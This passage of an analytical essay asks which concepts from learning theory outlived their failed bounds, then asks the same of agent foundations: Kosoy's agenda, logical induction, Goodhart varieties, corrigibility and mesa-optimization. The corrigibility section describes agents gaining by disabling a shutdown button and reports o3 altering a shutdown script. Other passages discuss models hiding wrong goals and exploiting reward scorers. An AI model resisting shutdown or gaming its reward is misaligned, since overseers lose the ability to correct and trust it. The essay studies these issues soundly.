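A rough lesson about rates has lasted better. Huggins (2013), in *Learning Theory*, points out that raising confidence takes few extra examples, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, while improving accuracy takes many. Bounds usually shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so doubling the data should cut the error by about 29%. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment on handwritten digits, test error fell like n^−0.43, or 26% per doubling. The rough rate was nearly right, even though two leading bounds grew with more data in the same experiment. This is only one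 experiment, and other tasks have different rates.

Huggins also credits the theory with two algorithms. Structural risk minimization led to support vector machines, and the question of whether a learner slightly better than chance could be made accurate led to AdaBoost. These algorithms are neither vocabulary nor guarantees, and people can use them without knowing any bound. For deep networks, though, they matter less than they did when Huggins wrote.

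Hoogland (2023), in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, thinks the classical theory does harm, because researchers guided by a wrong theory can neglect what matters. Hoogland sees its bounds as mainly "political benchmarks", which theorists compete to improve without learning much about networks. Hoogland also criticizes the vocabulary, calling VC dimension the wrong metric, margin theory oversold, and risk itself a weak foundation.

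Hoogland favours singular learning theory, which studies the structure within a model class, including the many weight settings that produce the same function. A commenter replied that this theory had not yet predicted non-trivial properties of real networks either. Hoogland counts a common language for theorists and experimenters among the benefits of a good theory, so the disagreement is partly about which vocabulary to keep.

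### Predictions instead of bounds

*Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* objects to treating generalization bounds as scientific explanations because no experiment can refute a correct bound. A proof settles whether the bound is true, and the bound need not predict what any network will do.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want a theory that experiments could refute. They call it "learning mechanics", by analogy with physics, and prefer accurate predictions about typical training runs to rigorous worst-case bounds. The theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble, meaning explicit about where it breaks down. Bousquet's qualitative use would not be enough for them, because they require quantitative statements that people can check.

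The clearest practical success of infinite-width theory concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Wider networks normally need a lower rate, so a rate tuned on a small model is too high for a large one. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, changes how the starting weights and learning rates scale with width, so that even very wide networks keep learning new features. The best rate then stays nearly constant as width grows, and engineers can tune it on a small model. Experiments with transformers confirmed this. Simon and colleagues concede that the theory describes infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

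In comments on *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, its author, who writes as LawrenceC, complained that learning mechanics had lowered its ambitions so far "as to be uninteresting", leaving out how training produces capable systems. After reading more of the work that Simon and colleagues cite, LawrenceC became slightly more positive, especially about mean-field theory, which uses methods from physics to describe very wide networks. Both judgements are reasonable, since predicting a good learning rate is useful but does not explain why a network generalizes.

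Learning mechanics also uses the older vocabulary. Simon and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that the datasets on which deep learning succeeds must share some structure. They report that researchers used the older concept of inductive bias to make accurate numerical predictions about diffusion models, which generate images. The researchers assumed particular biases, including a preference for local patterns. Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether deep learning minimizes some form of complexity. They note that this idea has had several names, including simplicity bias and maximum-margin bias, but has a precise form only in special settings.

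### What came before the theory

The strongest objection to crediting learning theory with this vocabulary is that much of it is older or came from elsewhere. Most of the early dates below come from the history in Stone's *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (1974), and the perceptron's date comes from the slides *ai milestones*.

| Date | Event | Concept |
|---|---|---|
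| 1931 | Larson splits educational data at random and measures how much a regression's fit "shrinks" on the second part | Held-out evaluation, overfitting |
| 1941 | Horst, predicting success in marriage, finds a drop in accuracy on a "check" sample | Overfitting |
| 1951 | Mosier, Cureton, Katzell and Wherry hold a symposium on cross-validation | Held-out evaluation |
| 1958 | Rosenblatt builds a perceptron that classifies small images | Background to margins |
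| 1962 | Novikoff limits the perceptron's mistakes by the margin | Margins |
| 1966–1971 | Vapnik and Chervonenkis draft, announce and prove their theorem | Uniform convergence, VC dimension |
| 1968 | Mosteller and Tukey give a clear general description of leaving out one case at a time | Held-out evaluation |
| 1974 | Stone uses cross-validation to choose a predictor as well as to assess it | Held-out evaluation |
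| 1980 | Mitchell argues that learning requires bias | Inductive bias |
| 1984 | Valiant defines learnability | PAC learning |
| 1990s | Vapnik and others develop support vector machines; Shawe-Taylor and others prove margin bounds | Margins |
| 1996 | Wolpert publishes his theorem on supervised learning | No free lunch |

Sample splitting is therefore at least 35 years older than the first draft of VC theory, and by 1931 researchers had also described overfitting, which they called "shrinkage". According to Stone, Larson drew such reckless conclusions from the shrinkage that Wherry responded the same year with the adjusted correlation coefficient, a formula that corrects for shrinkage without a second sample. Researchers have been able to choose between penalties and held-out data since then.

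Stone believed that choosing predictors by cross-validation worked better than choosing them by training error, but he had no theorem showing this and said that only numerical examples could yet support it. In *cross validation*, a page from his notebooks, the statistician Cosma Shalizi complains that many people credit computer scientists with inventing the method. The procedure has since become the basis of machine-learning competition, which *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reduces to "one simple trick", splitting data into training and test sets.

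### What the theory created, sharpened and adopted

The concepts that learning theory created have fared worst in practice. VC dimension and structural risk minimization both came from Vapnik and his colleagues, and engineers use neither for deep networks. Such a concept can still be useful after its bound fails. When Zhang and colleagues trained real networks on random labels, they were nearly measuring Rademacher complexity. Barak uses their experiment as an example of "theory without theorems", because it ruled out a family of explanations without proving anything new about bounds.

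Learning theorists adopted held-out evaluation from statistics and inductive bias from artificial intelligence, and added to both. Their analysis of the adaptive reuse of held-out data gave competition organizers a reason to limit the scores they publish, and their results on gradient descent characterized inductive bias exactly in linear regression.

Learning theory made the existing ideas of overfitting, margins and no free lunch more precise. Horst had noticed that a predictor's drop in accuracy on new data depended strongly on how it was constructed. Uniform convergence related the possible size of that drop to the number of models a learner could choose from. Novikoff used the distance from a decision boundary to bound the number of mistakes, and Vapnik later made that distance the quantity to maximize. Wolpert formalized a problem with induction that Hume had raised two centuries earlier.

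The objection therefore refutes the claim that learning theory invented the vocabulary, but learning theory may still have made borrowed ideas more exact. *The point of deep learning theory (and this blog)* distinguishes theory that guided practice from theory that organized what practitioners already knew. Support vector machines and the Ladder are examples of the first. Much of the work on overfitting is an example of the second, so it is hard to know how differently practitioners would have behaved without it.

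### The advice against large models

Learning-theory vocabulary can also mislead when it is used without its numerical bounds. For decades, people used "capacity" and "overfitting" to argue that models should be small. A standard textbook warned that models with zero training error would typically generalize poorly. The *overfitting* entry in a textbook glossary still recommends "far fewer parameters" than there are features in the training data. LawrenceC recalls that, if the VC results were taken as tight, no network with even 100,000 parameters should have been useful on new data. By the mid-2010s, networks with tens of millions of parameters were solving image problems that no other method could solve.

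The theorems did not justify this advice. The cat classifier's bound of 4.7 does not narrow down its true error, and the matching lower bounds apply only to the hardest distributions. People had turned "we cannot guarantee that this will work" into "this will not work". This supports the objection, because people drop such qualifications more easily from words than from theorems.

Calculating the bounds correctly would still have led an engineer to the same bad choices. Structural risk minimization rules out the cat classifier with 200,000 parameters before anyone trains it, and VC dimension ranked networks of different depths almost exactly backwards.

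Other parts of the theory, however, gave anyone who knew them good reason not to equate capacity with the number of parameters. Novikoff's bound does not depend on the number of coordinates, and support vector machines worked in spaces of very high dimension. Huggins cites a result on kernel regression in which the data occupy an infinite-dimensional space but the effective dimension grows only like ln n / ln ln n. For n = 50,000 examples, that is about 4.5, up to a constant factor.

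"Overfitting" was a useful diagnosis when people based it on measured training and test error, but it was misleading when they inferred it from a network's size. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* recounts that, before residual connections, adding layers often hurt accuracy because training failed, not because the network overfitted. Someone who assumed that a large network was overfitting would have shrunk it, whereas someone who checked the training error would have seen that it was high too and looked for a better way to train.

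Nobody can say how much the advice slowed progress. The same post describes other obstacles, including slow hardware and poor starting weights, which would have kept networks small anyway.

Part of the advice may still be sound. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) defends trading fit against simplicity when the data distribution is stable, as the theory assumes. It leaves open whether the good results of very complex, unregularized models have made that practice outdated. The evidence differs between settings. In Kim, Kotha and colleagues' experiments with scarce text, larger language models did better once weight decay was strong enough, which supports the preference for simplicity in that setting but not the limit on model size.

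### Conditions for survival

*thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response to Simon and colleagues, argues that finding the right basic quantities often comes before deep progress. For example, Newton's second law is informative because force, mass and acceleration each mean something apart from the equation. This suggests that a concept can outlast a failed theorem only if it means something without the theorem. Held-out error estimates what people care about, and a margin is still a distance even if every margin bound is vacuous. By contrast, the penalty in structural risk minimization is just a term in the bound, and VC dimension describes functions that training may never reach.

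Norms and sharpness meet this condition too, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The concept must also either supply held-out scores or help with a decision that those scores alone do not settle. Held-out scores show which of two networks is better, but not what to change in the worse one, which design to try first, or what a training objective should reward. Overfitting, inductive bias, margins and the no-free-lunch theorems help with those decisions, whereas the dropped concepts were meant to pick the better model.

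Together these conditions fit all eight cases, but that is weak evidence because they were chosen after the outcomes were known. There are 56 ways to choose five concepts out of eight, so a condition that picked five at random would match the survivors with probability 1/56. Someone who tried 40 such conditions would have about an even chance of finding a perfect match.

The eight cases are also not independent, since structural risk minimization uses the VC dimension and several of the complexity measures come from margin bounds. Whether a concept counts as a survivor or a failure also depends on how it is described. Margins and weight norms both failed to predict test error reliably, and both survived in training, margins as an objective and norms as weight decay, yet the table lists margins as a success and norms as a failure. A better test would apply the two conditions to concepts whose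 fate is still undecided and record the predictions in advance.

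## The same question for agent foundations

It is still unclear whether the concepts of agent foundations will last. The field attempts to build a mathematical theory of agents, which are systems that model the world and plan how to reach goals. This theory is meant as groundwork for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000 to speed up AI. MIRI turned to alignment around 2003 and concentrated on agent foundations from 2013.

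### Concepts before guarantees

Soares and Fallenstein gave MIRI's first full statement of the programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They argued that to trust a system smarter than people, researchers would have to know exactly what problem it should solve and why to expect it to succeed. The reasons to expect success depend on a design that did not exist yet, but researchers could start stating the problem at once.

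Soares and Fallenstein wanted "conceptual tools" for intelligence in general, like those Claude Shannon provided for computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Shannon removed this confusion in 1950 by describing the game as a tree of moves and replies that a program could in principle search. The full tree is far too large to search in practice, but the description made clear what a practical program's shortcuts have to approximate.

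MIRI later named this aim "deconfusion", which Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, describes as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". In his example, neither a ten-year-old nor a leading mathematician in 1700 could say what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides of an equation. A student today can, because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts and passed them on. Soares says that solving MIRI's problems would not directly show anyone how to build a safe system. The purpose was to give later developers a clear view of the task, since "precisely naming a problem is half the battle".

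Learning theory mostly began with questions that already had an exact form. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, for example, developed concepts such as the VC dimension while answering one. MIRI, by contrast, expected to spend years finding the right questions.

The programme's supporters wanted different things from it, though. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, separate four arguments for it. The most modest is that the work is somewhat useful. The deconfusion argument is that alignment is hopeless without clearer concepts, but it does not require a precise final theory. The other two arguments do require one. In one, the theory must be good enough to build at least one AI system that its makers understand, and in the other it must be able to predict any AI system, however it was made. Showing that no theory will predict every neural network therefore does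 not refute the deconfusion argument, but this also makes that argument harder to test.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy sets out to build a general theory of agents from learning theory and neighbouring fields, and she wants it to provide guarantees as well as concepts. She starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which combines Solomonoff induction with choosing the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and it is optimal only on average over all computable worlds. Kosoy asks why being optimal on average should make it do well in our world. Like the founders of PAC learning, she wants a guarantee that holds for every world in a class.

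The usual guarantee of this kind for agents is a regret bound. Over T steps,

regret = expected reward of the best policy − expected reward of the agent

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Suppose one slot machine pays out 60% of the time and another 40%. Over 1,000 plays, a gambler who uses only the worse machine has a regret of 200 payouts. One who tries each machine 50 times and then stays with whichever did better has a regret of about 14. A good regret bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

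Kosoy describes three obstacles to proving such bounds for agents in the real world. One is the trap, an irreversible mistake. In her example, action A leads permanently to a bad state in environment 1, and action B leads permanently to a good one. In environment 2 the outcomes are reversed. Suppose the reward per step is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. An agent that cannot tell the environments apart picks A with some probability p, so its expected regret over T steps is pT in environment 1 and (1 − p)T in environment 2. At least one of these is T/2 or more. Experience can't reduce this regret, because the agent has to make the irreversible choice before it has any experience.

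An agent can learn slowly even in a world without traps. Kosoy also imagines a terminal that pays a reward once the agent enters a password of 20 binary digits. A wrong entry only sends the agent back to the start. An agent that tries the roughly one million passwords one by one needs about 524,000 attempts on average. In classification, a class of a million rules is easy to search because each labelled example tests all the rules at once, but here each attempt eliminates only one password. A short description of the world therefore does not guarantee fast learning for an agent that has to act to get its data.

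The remaining obstacle is nonrealizability, which means that the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses. A Bayesian learner shifts its belief towards hypotheses that predict well, so it normally comes to trust the true one if it gave that hypothesis some weight at the start. But an agent that is part of the world cannot hold a complete model of it. If Alice and Bob each predict the other by simulation, the simulation never ends. Learning theory handles nonrealizability well for classification, for example with agnostic PAC learning, but Kosoy notes that much less is known for agents that act.

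Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, explains some of Kosoy's proposed solutions. To handle traps, the AI can hand any step over to a human. If the human avoids traps and at least sometimes acts optimally, an AI that takes only actions the human might plausibly take will avoid traps too, and it can hand over less and less often. To handle nonrealizability, Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. For example, a hypothesis can say that every odd-numbered bit is zero and leave the even-numbered bits open. Formally, this hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which the odd-numbered bits are zero, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case result over that set. Kosoy's master's thesis analyses the regret of such agents in a generalized slot-machine problem, so the agenda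 has produced guarantees, though so far for simple settings.

Byrnes doubts that such guarantees would make an AI safe. The argument for safety is that an AI that seized control of its own off-switch would score badly, so a proof that the AI scores well also proves that it won't seize control. But Byrnes expects powerful AI to improve its model of the world by planning and experimenting, much as an agent does. If so, one would have to rule out the dangerous behaviour before proving any regret bound. In reply to a related objection, Kosoy says she assumes nothing about how the algorithm works inside and uses the bound as a standard it should meet. That is a reasonable use of a bound, but it doesn't show how to find an algorithm that meets it.

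Kosoy also makes an argument for the theory that doesn't depend on any of its bounds. She writes that even if nobody calculates anything with the theory, knowing it "equips us with the right vocabulary to reason about the problem". She compares this to designing an engine, which is much easier for someone who understands heat, work, temperature and entropy, even if they reason informally.

### Five concepts from the field

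Whether agent foundations has produced vocabulary of that quality is easier to judge concept by concept. The table covers five of its better-known products.

| Concept | Mathematical result | Measurement in existing systems | Use outside the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | An algorithm that meets the definition | None | Little |
| Embedded agency | Proofs that some simple agents fail | None for the idea as a whole | Little |
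| Varieties of Goodhart's law | A calculation for one variety | Measured score against true quality | Research on reward models |
| Corrigibility | Proofs that some agents resist or seek shutdown | Shutdown tests | Philosophy, AI testing |
| Mesa-optimization | None | Behaviour, but rarely the internal process | A government research agenda |

**Logical induction** has the most impressive theorem. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it can't describe someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that some distant digit of π is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues solved this in 2016 by treating probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical statements. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. They proved that a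 computable algorithm can meet this condition. But the good properties appear only in the limit, with no useful guarantee about how long they take, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Like a vacuous bound, the theorem is correct but of little use to an engineer. Soares claims only that it gives an "interesting hint" about how probabilistic reasoning in mathematics could work.

**Embedded agency** is Demski and Garrabrant's term, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), for the situation of an agent that is part of the world it acts on. They contrast a video-game player, who is outside the game and can hold all of it in mind, with a robot that is smaller than its environment and made of the same material. They call their text an informal survey, and most of it sets out problems, one of which takes the form of a proof.

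An agent that knows its own program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it, and will take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic any "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the $10.
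3. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent can prove this much about itself.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that whenever a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P.

Given enough time, the agent therefore proves P and takes the $5. The example shows that an obvious way to formalize "what would happen if I did otherwise" fails for an agent that can reason about itself. No existing AI system chooses actions by searching for proofs about its own program, so the result is more useful as a warning to theorists than as a prediction.

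**Goodhart's law** is older than the field and comes from economics. In its popular form, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant divided it into four varieties in 2018. Take a reward model that scores a chatbot's answers:

- **Regressional:** the top-scoring answers are partly lucky, so their true quality is lower than their scores.
- **Extremal:** scores track quality among ordinary answers but not among the strange ones that optimization reaches.
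- **Causal:** longer answers tend to be better because careful writers produce both length and quality, so padding an answer raises its score and nothing else.
- **Adversarial:** someone with other aims learns what the scorer likes and exploits it.

The earlier calculation about random errors in a reward model's scores covers the regressional variety. It does not explain why true quality eventually fell in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who discussed which of the four varieties might be responsible. The distinction matters because discounting high scores is enough to handle the regressional variety, while the extremal variety calls for stopping optimization earlier or staying close to the original model.

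**Corrigibility** is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged in 2014 that nobody had managed to formalize it, and proposed a small test case, the shutdown problem. An agent that values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 0 gains by disabling its shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 12 instead, the agent gains by pressing the button itself. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, compensates the agent so that both outcomes are worth 10. The agent then has no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown, but it also has no reason to give up even 0.1 of value to repair a broken button. Soares and Fallenstein call this a partial solution.

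The problem has since attracted people outside MIRI. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes altered a script that was supposed to shut it down before it had finished its tasks. Anyone with access to the model can repeat this test without a theorem, but the test does not show why o3 altered the script. The cause may be a habit of finishing tasks rather than a plan to stay in operation. *Theory*, part of Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's 2025 survey, lists nine papers on corrigibility, and the same group's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) links six research agendas to the difficulty of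 maintaining it.

**Mesa-optimization** happens when training produces a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal of the training. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019. A year earlier, Soares had illustrated the idea with evolution, which selected for spreading genes but produced people who pursue their own goals and use birth control. There is no theorem about when training produces such a model. The network that learned to go right instead of fetching the coin shows that a model can learn the wrong goal, but not that it searches internally for ways to reach it. The dispute over counting arguments concerned a special case, models that hide such goals, and it also remains open because there is too little evidence about what training produces.

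Still, the idea has spread to the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The agenda lists a "hidden optimiser" among the reasons a model might do well on its training objective and yet act unsafely. This appears in the section on learning theory, alongside inductive bias.

The learning-theory cases suggested that a concept lasts if it means something without its theorem and helps with decisions that test scores alone do not settle. By that standard, corrigibility and the varieties of Goodhart's law should last, since both describe things people can observe and affect what developers reward and test for. Mesa-optimization should last if researchers learn to detect internal search. Otherwise, plainer terms for learning the wrong goal may replace it. Logical induction looks more like the VC dimension, because it exactly answers a question that few practitioners need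 to ask. Embedded agency is the hardest to predict, because it describes every real AI system but has so far changed few decisions about them.

### Without cheap tests

These predictions assume that the two fields are alike, but learning theory differs in that experiments repeatedly corrected how people used its terms. When people used "overfitting" to mean that a model was too large, anyone could train a larger one and measure its error on held-out data. Even so, the mistaken advice to avoid large models lasted for decades.

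Agent foundations has mostly lacked such corrections. Its main subject is AI that exceeds human abilities in general, and in 2014 nothing close to that existed. Some of the failures it studies would also be traps in Kosoy's sense. If an AI system permanently escapes human control, nobody can adjust the theory and run the experiment again. Soares admitted in 2018 that MIRI's progress had to be judged mainly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Confused concepts can survive long under those conditions, and researchers who share a confusion may mistake their agreement for clarity.

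The difference has shrunk. Language models now act as agents, so researchers can test whether they resist shutdown or exploit a faulty score. Kosoy told Will Petillo in an interview that her work and MIRI's had little contact with experiments, and that she hoped to set up an experimental group. But a model's acceptance of shutdown today is only indirect evidence about what a more capable model would do if it could tell when people were testing it.

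### Thermodynamics, cryptography and extrapolation

Thermodynamics is Kosoy's example of a theory whose concepts help even without calculation, but its history only partly supports her. Steam engines had been running for over a century when Sadi Carnot analysed the ideal engine in 1824, and much of the vocabulary came later. Carnot's analysis also led to a non-vacuous guarantee. An engine working between 100°C and 20°C can turn at most 21% of the heat it takes in into work, and any engine that did better would have refuted the theory. People can now reason loosely about heat and entropy because generations of engineers and physicists measured them, whereas agent foundations has no equivalent of the thermometer for agency or optimization.

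Cryptography is a closer match, because cryptographers also have to defend against opponents who do not exist yet. They prove that a system is secure if some assumption holds, for example that no computer can solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time. Kosoy hopes to find a similar proof that an AI design is aligned, or at least well-supported conjectures. The proof would not remove all doubt, just as a secure protocol does not protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. But researchers could then concentrate on checking the assumptions.

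This is a good answer to the complaint that useful theory about future systems is impossible, but a weaker defence of agent foundations as it stands. Cryptographers have spent decades attacking each other's assumptions, and a successful attack is easy to verify. They also have agreed definitions of what it means for a message to be secure. Agent foundations has few people looking for flaws and no agreed definition of an aligned agent. Its researchers are still looking for definitions, as cryptographers once had to, but nobody can be sure that suitable ones exist.

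Kosoy also argues that testing alone cannot show how results extrapolate. A trend may hold in every system measured so far and then change abruptly, or developers may switch to a different kind of algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein give an example of a search process that produced something its designers did not expect. In 2002 Bird and Layzell described an evolutionary algorithm meant to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks of the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant.

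Learning theory supports this argument. The guarantee for held-out evaluation covers only the distribution that the test examples came from, and the drop in accuracy on new ImageNet pictures showed how much that limit can matter. Testing current agents therefore guarantees nothing about future ones. Extrapolating to future agents needs some other justification, and a theory is the natural candidate.

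Double descent is the kind of abrupt change that Kosoy warns about. Measurements of small networks would have given the wrong forecast for large ones, but textbooks also gave the wrong forecast, and experiments settled the question. Kosoy's warning therefore does not show that the available theory can predict such changes. She argues that algorithms, as mathematical objects, can be studied without any data. However, she accepts that the theory also needs to know which properties of the world make it learnable, and that nobody has a mathematical description of these yet.

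Her most modest proposal may be the most realistic. If deep learning never gets a full theory, researchers could prove that a simple algorithm is aligned and then design a practical one by analogy. Deep Q-learning, which trains networks to play video games, was developed this way from a simpler method with a mathematical theory. Bousquet recommended using generalization bounds in much the same way, as a source of ideas for algorithms to test in experiments. The testing is the difficult step when a failure would be irreversible.

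### After MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI no longer puts its main effort into this work. In 2017 it began a second line of research that relied more on software engineering, and by December 2020 Soares judged that this second line had "largely failed". MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* then ranked policy and public communication above research. MIRI had come to think alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and after the release of ChatGPT it had found politicians and the public more willing than expected to take the danger seriously. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* expressed more hope for an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update, arguing that MIRI had more to contribute through research in the longer run.

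The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024 to work independently, according to a MIRI newsletter. Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

The decision is evidence about speed more than about the concepts. MIRI's main reason was lack of time, and in an autumn 2023 poll most of its researchers had expected AI of roughly human generality within ten years. Kosoy, who then thought dangerous AI was still several decades away, drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if policy delays such AI, somebody has to use the extra time to build the theory. But MIRI also wrote that the whole field, itself included, had made little progress compared with what was necessary, which is a serious admission for a programme that had promised clearer concepts in time to be useful.

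The research continues on a small scale. Kosoy's funding appeal for *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* describes a group of two, herself and Appel, which spent about $400,000 in a year. The money came from ARIA, a British government research agency, MIRI, and others. The appeal sought funding for a third researcher but raised nothing. The Shallow Review's 2025 survey lists ten papers under agent foundations and six under Kosoy's agenda. A new organization, AIXI Labs, plans to use the theory behind AIXI to strengthen the case that superintelligence is dangerous and to develop safeguards, according to its announcement on Matt Dellago's page on the forum LessWrong.

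Iliad, which organizes conferences on the mathematics of alignment, planned a five-day meeting on agent foundations for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. The topics included learning theory and logical induction. Iliad expected 150 to 200 people at its broader conference in Berkeley that August. In *Deconfusion*, the research group Dovetail still describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers have not yet agreed on basic concepts and methods. Dovetail says they have strong intuitions that certain things should have formal definitions, but that the work of finding those definitions "hasn't succeeded yet".
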